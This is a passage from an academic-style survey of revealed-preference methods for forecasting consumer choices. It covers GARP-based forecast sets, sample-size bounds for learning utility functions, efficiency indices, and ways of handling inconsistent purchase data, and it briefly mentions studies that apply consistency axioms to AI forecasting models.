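| 7 | 0 to 7 | 3 to 4 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | more than 2 and fewer than 6 |
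| 10 | 0 to 10 | more than 0 and fewer than 10 |
| 12 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 |

The forecast is most precise when she can only just afford her old bundles. If she has less money, she can't afford them, so her new choice doesn't show how she ranks it against them. If she has much more money, almost anything she buys will be better than her old bundles, so few choices would be inconsistent with her earlier ones.

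A tiny change in the budget can also make the prediction much less precise. With 7 to spend, she will buy at most four loaves, but with a cent less, the axioms allow her to spend everything on bread. Few people would change their shopping that much over a cent, but GARP doesn't require that small changes in income produce small changes in purchases. A forecaster who wants to rely on that property has to assume it separately, as Gauthier and colleagues did when they studied how much data the test requires.

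Incomplete records make the forecasts even wider. Crawford and Polisson (2016), in *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices*, describe a typical shopper in a panel of British households who scan their food purchases. She bought 2,901 different products over 207 days, most of them only once, so 98.4% of the daily prices are missing. Crawford and Polisson show that an observer can still compute a forecast set by allowing the missing prices to take any values consistent with the purchases. In their constructed example with three goods and five purchases, this set covers a large part of the new budget. It shrinks noticeably when the four missing prices are fixed at particular values consistent with the purchases.

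A wide forecast may still be enough to answer the question at hand. In the same example, Crawford and Polisson ask whether the shopper would be better off at the new budget, where she spends 16.2, than at one of the five old ones. They can't predict exactly what she would buy, but they can calculate that the change is worth between 1.65 and 9.05 to her, measured at the new prices. Both figures are positive, so a policy that caused this change would help her, though the range is too wide to tell by how much.

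### Narrowing the range with income-response curves

Researchers can usually narrow revealed preference forecasts by adding data or assumptions. Adams (2019), in *Mutually Consistent Revealed Preference Demand Predictions*, says that critics often dismiss these forecasts as too wide to be useful in practice, and that economists have responded by combining them with estimates of how purchases change with income.

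An *Engel curve* shows how much of each good people buy at different levels of spending when prices stay the same. Researchers can estimate one from a survey in which many households face the same prices but have different amounts to spend. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2008), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, use these curves to find the tightest possible bounds on how consumers respond to price changes. For each set of past prices, they move along the curve until they reach the bundle the shopper could only just afford at the new budget. A smaller bundle would give a weaker inequality, because she would have spent less on it. A larger one would be unaffordable at the new budget and give no inequality.

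Suppose the estimated curves show that, at both price lists in data set A, doubling the shopper's spending would double her purchases of each good. We want to forecast what she will buy at prices (1, 1) with 10 to spend. We could infer almost nothing about this from her two purchases alone. With the curves, we can scale both purchases up until they cost exactly 10 at the new prices, which gives about (5.7, 4.3) and (4.3, 5.7), and conclude that she will buy between 4.3 and 5.7 loaves.

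The improvement is smaller at prices (1, 4). The scaled bundles, about (2.5, 1.9) and (1.6, 2.1), imply that she will buy at least 2.5 loaves but don't rule out her spending all her money on bread. At the new prices, tea is more expensive relative to bread than in either past purchase. With two goods, we can get both an upper and a lower limit only if the past data include some prices at which tea was relatively cheaper than now and others at which it was relatively more expensive. Engel curves therefore solve the problem of unfamiliar spending levels, but only partly solve that of unfamiliar prices.

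The method treats different households as if they were the same shopper with more or less money. If richer households also have different tastes, the curve mixes the effect of income with the effect of tastes, and the bounds could exclude what a particular household would buy. Adams describes the forecasts as being for a *representative consumer*, a fictional shopper who buys what the average household buys.

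The estimated bundles also have to satisfy GARP before anyone can use them to forecast, and Adams reports that in every application she knew of, some of them violated it. Sampling error could cause this even if every household in the survey were consistent. Researchers have sometimes discarded the years responsible for the violations, which leaves wider bounds. More often they have made the smallest changes to the estimated bundles that bring them into line with GARP.

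### Narrowing the range with assumptions about utility

Without a survey, a forecaster could assume that purchases scale in proportion to spending. Utility functions with this property are called *homothetic*, and Varian devised a test of whether purchases are consistent with one. Data set A passes, so a forecaster who assumed homotheticity would get the same ranges as from the Engel curves above. But two purchases would rarely be enough to show that the assumption was wrong, and it is wrong for many goods, such as bread, since people who become twice as rich don't usually eat twice as much of it.

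A weaker assumption is *quasi-homotheticity*, under which purchases change along a straight line as spending rises but needn't be proportional to it. Crawford and De Rock cite a result that any purchases satisfying GARP are also consistent with quasi-homotheticity, provided that no two of the price lists are proportional to each other. The assumption therefore doesn't narrow the forecast set either. A bundle belongs to the set if the data still pass the test after we add it, so two tests that always agree produce the same set. Concavity has no effect on forecasts for the same reason.

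The most common approach is to assume a formula for the utility function, estimate its unknown numbers from the data, and calculate the best bundle at the new budget. This forecasts a single bundle instead of a range, but most of that precision may come from the assumed formula. The example below compares what three formulas predict the shopper in data set A will buy with 10 at prices (1, 4).

| Formula | Fit to the two purchases | Forecast |
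|---|---|---|
| Constant spending shares (Cobb-Douglas) | Inexact, because she spent 40% on bread the first time and 60% the second | 5 loaves, if we use the average share |
| Constant elasticity of substitution | Exact | About 3.1 loaves |
| The smaller of b + 2t − 10 and 2b + t − 10 | Exact | 10 loaves |

A *constant elasticity of substitution* means that when the relative price of tea rises by 1%, the ratio of bread to tea in her shopping rises by a fixed percentage. That formula and the last one both fit her purchases perfectly, yet one predicts more than three times as much bread as the other. Someone who fitted only one of them would see no sign of a problem. Crawford and De Rock add that economists who use these formulas include a random error term to cover whatever the formula can't explain, and that the combined model can then account for any data. In the first row, for instance,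 an error term would account for the difference between 40% and 60%, so the poor fit would not count as a contradiction.

Tebaldi, Torgovitsky and Yang show how wide a forecast can be when researchers don't assume a formula for people's preferences. They study demand for health insurance in the marketplace that California set up under the Affordable Care Act, and allow for nearly any pattern in the parts of people's preferences that the data don't record. They estimate that cutting the monthly subsidy by $10 would reduce the share of subsidized adults with coverage by between 1.8% and 6.7%. People in this setting choose one plan from a list, whereas in Varian's they divide a budget between goods, but the forecaster's problem is the same. The range excludes zero, but its upper end is nearly four times its lower end, which matters to a government deciding whether the savings are worth the loss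 of coverage.

Another assumption, *separability*, lets the forecaster ignore most of what the shopper buys. If bread and tea are separable from everything else, her preferences between bundles of bread and tea don't depend on how much she has of other goods. All our two-good examples implicitly assumed this, unless she buys only bread and tea. Without separability, a rise in the price of jam could change how she divides her money between bread and tea, even if their prices stay the same. For example, if she mostly eats bread with jam, she might buy less bread and more tea. A forecaster who assumed separability would wrongly conclude that her tastes were inconsistent, or would give the wrong range.

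Crawford and De Rock call separability a very strong but very useful assumption, since it allows researchers to study the market for a few related goods without data on all the others. It can also narrow a forecast, because the purchases within each group have to satisfy GARP on their own. But it is difficult to test, because the conditions for the basic version are nonlinear and a standard linear-programming solver can't check them. They become linear only under a stronger version, in which total utility is the sum of the utilities from each group. Even with separability, the forecaster still needs to predict how much the consumer will spend on the group as a whole.

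### Forecasting several budgets at once

A government considering two tax reforms needs a forecast for each. Adams points out that if it computes two forecast sets and picks a bundle from each, the two bundles can contradict each other, even though each is consistent with all of the shopper's past choices.

Her example uses the purchases in data set A, scaled down so that the shopper spends 1 each time. In our units, the shopper spends 10 under either reform, and prices are (1.5, 1.2) after the first and (1.2, 1.5) after the second. The forecast set runs from about 2.2 to 4.4 loaves for the first reform and from about 2.8 to 5.6 for the second. Suppose we forecast four loaves and 3.3 boxes of tea under the first reform, and three loaves and 4.3 boxes under the second. Both forecasts are within their ranges. But the first bundle would cost only about 9.8 under the second reform, and the second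 bundle would cost only about 9.6 under the first, so the shopper would reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other.

The two new budget lines cross at about 3.7 units of each good. A pair of forecasts fails if it has her buying more than 3.7 loaves under the first reform and fewer than 3.7 under the second. If we spread the possible forecasts evenly across both ranges, one pair in nine fails.

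This complicates the computation because the set of consistent pairs isn't convex. For instance, buying 4.4 loaves under the first reform and 3.8 under the second is consistent, and so is buying 3.6 and 2.8, but buying the averages, 4.0 and 3.3, is not. Linear programming only works on convex sets, so the method that finds the forecast set for one reform can't find the set of consistent pairs.

Adams solves the problem by adding variables that can only be 0 or 1. For any two budgets a and b, old or new, R_ab equals 1 if the shopper's choice at a ranks at least as high as her choice at b. Write x_a for her choice at a, p_a for the prices there and m_a for her spending. The conditions are:

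- p_a·x_b > (1 − R_ab) m_a. If R_ab is 0, she must have been unable to afford x_b when she chose x_a.
- R_ab + R_bc ≤ 1 + R_ac. If x_a ranks at least as high as x_b, and x_b at least as high as x_c, then x_a ranks at least as high as x_c.
- p_b·x_a ≥ R_ab m_b. If R_ab is 1, x_a must not have been strictly cheaper than x_b when she chose x_b.

A solver then searches for quantities and 0–1 values that satisfy all the conditions. In the contradictory pair above, she could afford each bundle when she chose the other, so the first condition forces both corresponding variables to equal 1. The third condition then requires each bundle to cost at least 10 under the other reform, but neither does.

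This is called a *mixed-integer linear program*. Such programs are harder in principle than ordinary linear programs, but standard software can solve those of moderate size. An alternative, which Adams credits to Kitamura and Stoye, is to list every consistent pattern of choices across the budgets and require the forecasts to match one of them. For seven annual budgets and five goods, the list has 336,467 patterns, while Adams's preferred version of her program has 84 variables. She acknowledges that listing the patterns may be easier when the budget lines rarely cross, because there are then few patterns.

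The forecaster doesn't always need to check forecasts for different budgets against each other. If only the price of bread changes and total spending stays the same, the new budget lines don't cross at any bundle that contains both goods, so separate forecasts can't contradict each other. A government comparing several rates of bread tax could therefore forecast each rate independently. Adams also proves that every bundle in a single forecast set belongs to at least one consistent combination, so requiring joint consistency never narrows the range at any one budget. A forecaster who needs only one consistent combination can pick a forecast for the first budget, treat it as a real purchase, and compute the forecast set for the next budget from the enlarged record.

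Joint consistency matters when comparing the budgets. In Adams's example, the two ranges considered separately would allow the shopper to buy up to 1.7 fewer loaves under the second reform than under the first. Excluding the contradictory pairs reduces that maximum to about 0.9 loaves.

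## How many observations a reliable forecast needs

A forecast set contains the purchases that would be consistent with the shopper's record, but it doesn't show how often a particular forecast will be right or how many more purchases a forecaster would need to see before it became accurate. Computer scientists who study these questions treat the shopper's budgets as random. Each day's prices and the amount she has to spend are drawn from the same probability distribution, which the forecaster doesn't know. The forecaster sees what she buys on a number of days and has to predict what she will buy on later ones.

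Explaining old purchases is easier than predicting new ones, as Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) point out in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*. Afriat's construction always finds a utility function that explains consistent purchases, but writing that function down takes as much space as listing the purchases. Such a function tends to overfit, reproducing accidental patterns in the recorded purchases and predicting new ones badly.

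A class of utility functions is *learnable* if, for any error rate ε and any risk δ, the forecaster can fix in advance a sufficient number of purchases, m. After seeing m purchases, the forecaster must have at least a 1 − δ chance of finding a rule that is wrong on at most a share ε of future budgets. The same m must work for every shopper whose utility function is in the class and for every probability distribution that might generate her budgets.

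### Why consistency alone is not enough

Suppose bread and tea both cost $1, and the shopper's spending is equally likely to be at any of 100,000 levels between $6 and $7. At each level, she buys either only bread or only tea. Any pattern of bread and tea across the levels satisfies GARP, because the budget lines never cross. By Afriat's theorem, each pattern has a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function that explains it.

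Suppose the forecaster has seen 1,000 purchases. They cover at most 1% of the levels and give no information about the rest. Averaged over all possible patterns, every forecasting method will be wrong at least 49.5% of the time. Collecting a million purchases wouldn't solve the problem, because we could divide the range into 100 million levels.

The *fat-shattering dimension* measures how much freedom of this kind a class allows. Suppose we choose some budgets, a threshold quantity of bread for each, and a margin. The class shatters these budgets if, for every way of labeling them "high" or "low", some shopper in the class buys at least the margin more than the threshold at every "high" budget and at least the margin less at every "low" one. The dimension is the largest number of budgets the class can shatter. In the example, the class can shatter any number of budgets with a threshold of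 three loaves and a margin of one loaf, so the dimension is infinite.

*Learning from revealed preference* (Beigman and Vohra, 2006) was the first paper to study the forecaster's problem this way. It showed that the class of all demand functions has unbounded complexity and is therefore not learnable. Requiring utility to be increasing and concave doesn't help, for the same reason that it didn't narrow the forecast set. The result concerns guarantees that hold for every set of probabilities, so some forecasts can still succeed. For example, if the shopper only ever faces five different budgets, a forecaster will soon have seen them all.

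Beigman and Vohra also found classes that are learnable, including one that limits how sharply purchases can change. Suppose the shopper never changes her bread purchases by more than four loaves per extra dollar she spends. Her spending must then differ by at least 50 cents for her to go from one loaf above a threshold to one loaf below it. The class can therefore shatter at most three budgets between $6 and $7, so its dimension over this range is finite.

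Gauthier and colleagues extend this result and give a formula for the number of purchases. If a change in prices or income never changes what the shopper buys by more than L times as much, and there are ℓ goods, then a sufficient number is on the order of

(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)].

ε is the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles, not the share of wrong predictions. Halving ε multiplies the main term by at least 32 with two goods, 128 with four and 8,192 with ten. These are worst-case figures, and many shoppers would be much easier to predict. Still, they suggest that a forecaster who assumes only that demand is smooth needs a very large number of observations unless there are few goods.

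The formula covers every choice rule that changes gradually, including rules that violate GARP, so it doesn't require the shopper to have preferences. Because the guarantee comes from smoothness, consistency alone isn't enough, though it might reduce the number of purchases required when the forecaster combines it with other assumptions.

### Sample sizes for simpler tastes

Zadimoghaddam and Roth studied shoppers with *linear* utility, for whom each unit of a good is worth a fixed amount, whatever else they buy. In their model, each good is in limited supply. The shopper buys the good that gives her the most value per dollar until it runs out, then the next best, and so on until she has spent her budget.

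Each purchase then limits how much she can value one good relative to another. If she buys all the available bread before any tea when a loaf costs twice as much as a box of tea, a loaf must be worth at least two boxes of tea to her. The forecaster keeps a lower and an upper limit on this ratio for every pair of goods, and updates them after each purchase. The forecast can be wrong only if a new price ratio falls between the two limits and the order in which she buys those two goods affects what she ends up buying. This rarely happens after many purchases, because if such price ratios were common, one of them would probably have come up already and tightened the limits.

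With n goods, their method needs on the order of (n²/δ) × ln(n²/δ) purchases, where δ is both the error rate and the risk of exceeding it. For ten goods and a δ of 10%, this is about 6,900, ignoring a constant factor. The method also covers shoppers who value each extra unit of a good less as they buy more of it, provided the value doesn't fall too abruptly. For these shoppers, it has to keep limits for many quantities of each good. With ten steps per good, the same formula gives about 1.7 million purchases, and the forecasts are only approximately right.

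In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) reduced the number of observations needed for linear utility by a factor of d, the number of goods, and showed that no method could do substantially better. They also gave sample sizes for other common utility formulas. The table shows how these depend on d and the error rate ε, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

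| Utility function | Order of purchases needed | Ten goods, 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d/ε | 100 |
| Value per unit falls in up to κ steps of known length | κd/ε | 500 with five steps |
| Constant elasticity of substitution, with the elasticity known | d/ε | 100 |
| Goods wanted in fixed proportions | Constant | Doesn't depend on d or ε |

Choices are easiest to predict when people want goods in fixed proportions, because a shopper who wants two boxes of tea with every loaf of bread reveals that ratio in a single purchase.

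A forecaster who can set the prices might need fewer observations than one who relies on prices that arise by chance. Balcan and colleagues also study this case, motivated by sellers who vary their prices to learn about demand. The goal here is to find the utility function exactly. If utility has constant elasticity of substitution, a fixed number of well-chosen budgets is enough, however many goods there are. If utility is linear, the number of budgets grows with the number of goods times the number of binary digits needed to write each value.

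Most of these figures assume that the shopper's utility function belongs to the class, and the previous section showed how much can go wrong if it doesn't. Balcan and colleagues extend their result for linear utility to shoppers who depart from it on a small share of budgets, but shoppers whose tastes are far from linear will still be hard to predict.

### A guarantee for one shopper at a time

Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2021), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, reach a more optimistic conclusion with a weaker requirement. They ask whether, for one shopper and one new budget, the forecast set eventually shrinks to her actual choice as the record of her purchases grows. The number of purchases needed can differ between shoppers.

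They prove that it does if her preferences satisfy four conditions and the prices in the record eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible set of prices. The conditions are:

- Her preferences are *continuous*, so tiny changes in a bundle never reverse a strict preference.
- They are *monotone*, so she prefers having more.
- They are *strictly convex*, so she prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one.
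- They are *Lipschitzian*, which roughly means that the gap between two neighboring indifference curves can't be more than a fixed multiple wider in one place than in another.

The proof first shows that if the consumer prefers x to y, a finite number of purchases will reveal this, directly or through a chain of comparisons. If one of her preferences never showed up in her purchases, there would be a different preference ordering that led to exactly the same purchases at all prices. An earlier theorem by Andreu Mas-Colell rules this out for Lipschitzian preferences.

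At the new prices, she strictly prefers her actual choice to every other bundle she could afford. Her record will eventually reveal each of these preferences, and each time it rules out a bundle, it also rules out the bundles very close to that one. Since the budget is bounded, a finite number of these regions covers every bundle more than a distance ε from her actual choice. A finite record therefore rules out all of those bundles, which is enough to forecast her choice to within ε.

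This doesn't contradict Beigman and Vohra's result, because here the number of purchases can depend on the shopper. The forecaster needs a longer record for a shopper who often switches between bread and tea as her spending rises than for one who never switches, and doesn't know in advance which kind a given shopper is. The theorem doesn't give the number of purchases needed, and any fixed number leaves some pairs of bundles unranked. A revised version by Kübler and colleagues (2022) adds that a single number can be enough for every set of prices in a closed and bounded region, but that number still depends on the shopper.

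Without the Lipschitzian condition, the theorem fails and the forecasts may not converge. Kübler and colleagues find this surprising, because no finite record of choices can show whether a shopper satisfies the condition.

### What transitivity adds with a finite list

Many forecasting problems involve a list of options rather than a budget. *Learning from Rational Behavior* (2015) treats this as a separate field, preference learning, where the usual task is to rank a set of distinct items. Without prices, transitivity is the only axiom that helps the forecaster.

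Suppose an agent has a strict ordering of 100 outcomes and always answers according to it. The outcomes form 4,950 pairs, but a forecaster can find the ordering without asking about every pair. The forecaster adds one outcome to the list at a time, asking the agent to compare it with the middle outcome of the list so far, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs to, and so on until only one place is left. Placing the hundredth outcome takes at most seven questions, and building the whole list takes at most 573. The answers for the remaining pairs, at least 4,377 of them, follow from the ordering.

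No method can guarantee finding the full ordering of 100 outcomes in fewer than 525 yes-or-no questions. There are about 10^158 possible orderings, and each answer might eliminate only half of those that remain.

The forecaster has to choose the questions well to achieve this. They can rank two neighboring outcomes in the ordering only by asking about that pair directly, because no third outcome lies between them. A random set of 573 pairs would include only about 11 of the 99 neighboring pairs on average.

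A forecaster who can tolerate some errors doesn't need to find the whole ordering. The relevant dimension is now the largest number of pairs for which every combination of answers is possible. With transitivity it is 99, because any 100 pairs among 100 outcomes contain a loop, and the answers can't go all the way around it. Without transitivity it is 4,950. The number of random questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in line with this dimension, so it depends on how many outcomes there are and not on how many pairs they form. (Economists have calculated the same dimension for theories of choice under uncertainty, and for some of them it is infinite.)

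The forecaster needs more questions if the agent's answers are noisy. Suppose each answer independently has a 90% chance of matching the agent's ordering. Then about 57 of the 573 answers will be wrong, and a single early error can put an outcome in the wrong half of the list. Asking each question 13 times and taking the majority answer would give the exact ordering about 94% of the time, but would take 7,449 questions, more than the number of pairs.

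In practice, error rates vary between pairs. An agent that is almost indifferent between two outcomes might choose its preferred one only 60% of the time, and the forecaster would then need several hundred repetitions to be equally sure which one it prefers. Those repetitions often aren't worth doing, because ranking two such outcomes in the wrong order has little effect on most other predictions.

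### Testing whether the axioms improve forecasts

These results concern what a forecaster can guarantee. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) studies whether the axioms improve forecasts of real people. It uses Chronos-2, an Amazon model for forecasting time series that had already been trained on many unrelated ones. The test data come from an experiment that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014, in which 154 people each divided a budget between three goods at 50 different sets of prices. Only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP.

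The researchers created 50,000 artificial consumers and trained the model further on these consumers' choices, changing only 1–2% of its parameters. For each artificial consumer, a program picked a random bundle on each budget and kept it only if it didn't create a GARP violation with the consumer's earlier choices. If it found no such bundle after a set number of attempts, it stopped. The model never trained on real participants' choices. For each participant, it received the first 35 choices and the upcoming prices, then predicted the next choices.

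The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles. The baselines are Chronos-2 without the extra training and a random bundle that uses up the budget.

| Number of choices predicted | Random bundle | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 after training on GARP-consistent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 |
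| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 |

The extra training reduced the error by 31% for the first choice and by 17–18% over longer periods. The 31% figure depends on a single choice per person, so the 17–18% figure is probably more reliable. When predicting ten choices, the average error fell from about 37% to about 31% of bundle size, and forecasts improved for 121 of the 154 participants and got worse for the other 33. The trained model was slightly better at predicting people who satisfied GARP than people who didn't.

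The experiment doesn't show that GARP was responsible for the improvement. The artificial consumers always spent exactly 100, as the real participants did, and faced prices similar to those in the experiment. Even consumers who choose at random buy less of a good on average when its price rises, because the same money buys less. The extra training could have taught the model these patterns, which have little to do with consistent preferences. To separate the two explanations, Aguiar and Kashaev would need to train another copy of the model on random choices not screened for GARP, but they don't report doing so. They also don't compare their model with a standard utility formula fitted to each person's first 35 choices.

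Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the axioms to make an AI system's own choices more consistent. A developer would give a language model a role and a budget, ask it to divide the money between goods at many prices, and calculate the efficiency index of its answers. Training would then penalize the model by one minus the index. The developer wouldn't need to know the right answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the model's choices are with each other. Andrews proposes similar penalties for probability judgments and for choices under uncertainty.

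He reports no experiments with these penalties but cites some related evidence. Paleka and colleagues found that language models whose probability estimates were more consistent with one another also forecast events more accurately. This correlation might arise simply because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Aguiar and Kashaev worry that such a penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways and that its strength would be hard to set. They also cite evidence that the efficiency index is very sensitive to how researchers design the test. They still describe the two approaches as complementary, because one shapes a model's training data and the other penalizes its mistakes.

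### Forecasting outside the sample

The learning guarantees all assume that new budgets come from the same distribution as the old ones. Zadimoghaddam and Roth say the learning problem is only meaningful if the choices come from some distribution. Kübler and colleagues' theorem doesn't use probabilities, but it requires the observed prices to fill in the region where the forecaster wants to make predictions. Aguiar and Kashaev also tested their model on prices like those in its training data.

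The household from the first section, facing a new tax on bread, might not meet this condition. Suppose its utility is linear, a loaf of bread has always cost between one and two times as much as a box of tea, and the household has always bought all the available bread before any tea. From this record, a forecaster could predict perfectly which good the household would buy first while prices stayed in that range. A loaf must be worth at least two boxes of tea to the household, but it could be worth two and a half boxes or ten. If the tax raises the price of a loaf to that of three boxes, the record doesn't show which good the household will buy first. A longer record at the old prices wouldn't help, however low the measured error rate became.

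Evaluators have the same problem when an AI system meets situations unlike those in its tests. The forecast set doesn't depend on how the budgets arise, so it remains valid after the tax if the household's preferences are stable. However, it is often very wide at unfamiliar prices.

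## Handling choices that run in cycles

The forecasts so far relied on purchases that fit some preference ordering, but Dziewulski and colleagues note that real purchase records very often violate GARP.

Data set B, which failed the test earlier, shows the problem. The shopper bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), spending 10 each time. Suppose we want to forecast what she will buy at prices (1, 1) with 6 to spend. Both old bundles cost exactly 6, so she must like her new choice at least as much as each of them. If she buys b loaves and 6 − b boxes of tea, that bundle would have cost 12 − b on the first occasion and 6 + b on the second. Neither cost can be below 10, so b must be at most 2 and at least 4. No number meets both conditions, so the forecast set is empty.

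Because the record violates GARP, the set is empty at every other budget, but the three-step procedure can fail to show this. With 5 to spend, she can't afford either old bundle, so the procedure finds no restrictions and returns the whole budget line.

The shopper will still buy something at the new prices. To predict what, we have to ignore some of the recorded choices or relax part of the theory, and the prediction depends heavily on which choices we ignore or which part we relax.

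### Shrinking the budgets

Afriat proposed the efficiency index in the early 1970s. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence that the shopper preferred the chosen bundle to another only if the other bundle cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, starting with those between bundles of nearly equal cost. The index is the highest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP. An observer can find it by repeatedly testing a value of e and halving the range that must contain the answer.

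In data set B, each rejected bundle cost 8 when the shopper spent 10. At e = 0.8, the reduced budget is also 8, so the comparisons no longer show a strict preference and she could be indifferent between the two bundles. The index is therefore 0.8. One utility function that fits this reading is the smaller of b + 2t and 2b + t, for b loaves and t boxes of tea. It gives both her bundles a utility of 8, and nothing she could have bought for 8 on either day has a higher utility.

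If we apply the index to her past purchases, the new bundle must have cost at least 8, rather than 10, on each old occasion, so b must be between 2 and 4. This forecast is useful, but it assumes that the shopper will be exact on the third occasion after being imprecise on the first two.

If we give the new purchase the same 20% allowance, it shows a preference only over bundles that cost 4.8 or less. Her old bundles cost 6, so nothing limits the forecast, and she might buy anywhere from 0 to 6 loaves. Even a 1% allowance would have this effect, because both old bundles cost exactly what she has to spend. If she had 7.5 to spend, the old bundles would count again under the 20% allowance, but the forecast would still run from 0.5 to 7 loaves.

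### What a score of 0.8 means

Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret the index as a measure of wasted spending, so that a shopper with a score of 0.8 wastes 20% of her money. Echenique argues against this interpretation, which he finds throughout the applied literature, in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021). A shopper wastes money only if she could have reached some goal for less. That goal can't be her utility, because no utility function is compatible with her choices.

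If the goal is instead to obtain the same bundles for less, the index doesn't match the possible saving. Suppose a shopper spends 10 on each of two days, buying (4, 8) at prices (0.5, 1) and (10, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). Her index is 0.8, which implies a waste of 20%. But if she had bought each bundle on the other day, the first would have cost 8 and the second 5, for a total of 13 instead of 20, a saving of 35%.

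Echenique accepts the narrower claim that, for any utility function we might attribute to a shopper with a score of 0.8, there is at least one purchase, and possibly only one, where she could have reached the same utility while spending almost 20% less. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) adds that we can't tell from purchases whether a shopper overspends in this way or makes a different mistake, choosing a bundle at least as good as any clearly cheaper one but overlooking better ones that cost nearly as much. For continuous, increasing utility functions, both descriptions fit exactly the same data.

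The index is also a poor way to compare people. Echenique describes two shoppers who each make ten purchases and switch between two sets of tastes, one that puts 90% of the budget into one good and one that puts 90% into the other. Alice uses the second set only once and Bob alternates, yet both score 0.8. Breaking a loop's weakest comparison is enough to remove the loop, so the index doesn't measure how many loops there are. We could forecast well from Alice's other nine purchases, but to forecast Bob's next purchase we would need to notice that he alternates.

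*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* compared people's consistency scores in an experiment with risky choices to the same people's scores for supermarket purchases, and found no correlation on any of four measures. A forecaster therefore can't use a person's laboratory score to decide how much to allow for mistakes in her shopping. Scores were moderately correlated across three experimental tasks given to a second group of 302 people.

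### Changing as few purchases as possible

Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 to drop as few purchases as possible to make the rest consistent. This distinguishes Alice from Bob, because we need to drop only one of Alice's ten purchases but five of Bob's. In data set B, we have to drop one of the two purchases, but we can't tell which. If we keep the first, we predict that the shopper will buy at most two loaves at the new budget, and if we keep the second, at least four. These ranges share only their endpoints with the efficiency index's forecast of two to four loaves.

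Varian suggested giving each purchase its own efficiency number and keeping the numbers as close to 1 overall as possible. In data set B, lowering one number to just under 0.8 and leaving the other at 1 is enough to remove the cycle. The new bundle must then satisfy one old condition in full and the other with a 20% allowance, so only a very narrow range of bundles is possible.

| Repair | What changes | Loaves forecast at prices (1, 1) with 6 to spend |
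|---|---|---|
| None | | None possible |
| Efficiency index, past purchases only | Both old budgets count at 80% | 2 to 4 |
| Efficiency index, all purchases | The new budget also counts at 80% | 0 to 6 |
| Houtman and Maks | One old purchase is missing | 0 to 2, or 4 to 6 |
| Varian | One old budget counts at just under 80% | Almost exactly 2, or almost exactly 4 |

Varian's repair gives the most precise forecasts in the table because it assumes that she made only one mistake and that it was as small as possible, but two purchases are too little evidence to justify that assumption.

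A forecaster can't usually avoid the choice by using the utility function that fits the purchases best, because when purchases violate GARP there may be no best fit. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) shows that among continuous, increasing utility functions there usually isn't one. It studies *loss functions*, which score how badly a given utility function explains a set of purchases. Two of them correspond to the efficiency index and to Varian's version. A third measures how much of each budget the utility function ranks above what the shopper bought, and a fourth measures how far her purchases are from the nearest consistent ones. With the last three, whichever utility function the forecaster picks, another has a lower loss whenever the purchases violate GARP. With the efficiency index, a best fit exists only for a rare set of such records. Houtman and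 Maks's count always has a best fit because it takes only whole-number values.

Data set B has no best fit under Varian's approach. If a utility function ranks (4, 2) above (2, 4), the first purchase counts as a mistake. Because (4, 2) cost exactly 80% of that day's budget, the first purchase's efficiency number must be below 0.8. It can be 0.79, 0.799, or anything closer to 0.8, and closer is better, so there is always a better fit. At exactly 0.8 the shopper would have to be indifferent between the two bundles, and then the second purchase would also be a mistake, because she could have had an equally good bundle that day for 8. The efficiency index does have a best fit for data set B, the utility function above that gives both bundles a utility of 8, but only because the two rejected bundles happened to cost the same share of the budget.

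Chen, Lanier and Quah trace part of the difficulty to borderline records. Suppose a shopper spends 12 on (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) one day and 12 on (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) the next. The first bundle would have cost exactly 12 on the second day, so the purchases violate GARP. If she had bought (3.99, 4.02) on the first day, they would satisfy it. No measure can detect every violation and also avoid jumping in response to tiny changes. A measure that never jumps has to score both records as consistent, as the efficiency index does by giving each a 1.

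Their solution resembles Varian's approach to consistent data, which kept every utility function that explained the purchases. They conclude that the shopper prefers one bundle to another if every utility function that fits well enough ranks it higher. They tested this on American households by asking how much more of other drinks would compensate for a 25% cut in soda. The efficiency index, Varian's version of it and Houtman and Maks's count gave broadly similar answers, and Varian's consistently gave the narrowest range. Whether a best fit exists is also less of a problem for narrower classes of utility function, such as homothetic ones, where a suitable loss function always has one.

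### Treating violations as noise

The repairs above don't show where the mistakes came from. The shopper may have chosen consistently while the purchases were recorded wrongly. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a test for this that Varian proposed in 1985. It finds the smallest proportional changes to the recorded quantities that would remove every violation, then compares them with the recording errors we would expect.

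For data set B, the smallest correction adds about 8% to both quantities on the first day and subtracts about 16% of the bread and 4% of the tea on the second. A mirror-image correction works equally well. If recording errors are independent and normally distributed, the test rejects consistency at the 5% level when the errors' standard deviation is below about 6.5%. That would be a large error for a supermarket scanner but not for a household recalling last month's shopping. The forecast is more than 2.6 loaves with the first correction and fewer than 3.4 with the mirror image.

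*Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) applies the same idea to forecasts. The researcher specifies a condition that the measurement errors satisfy on average, then combines it with the revealed preference inequalities to bound average purchases at new prices.

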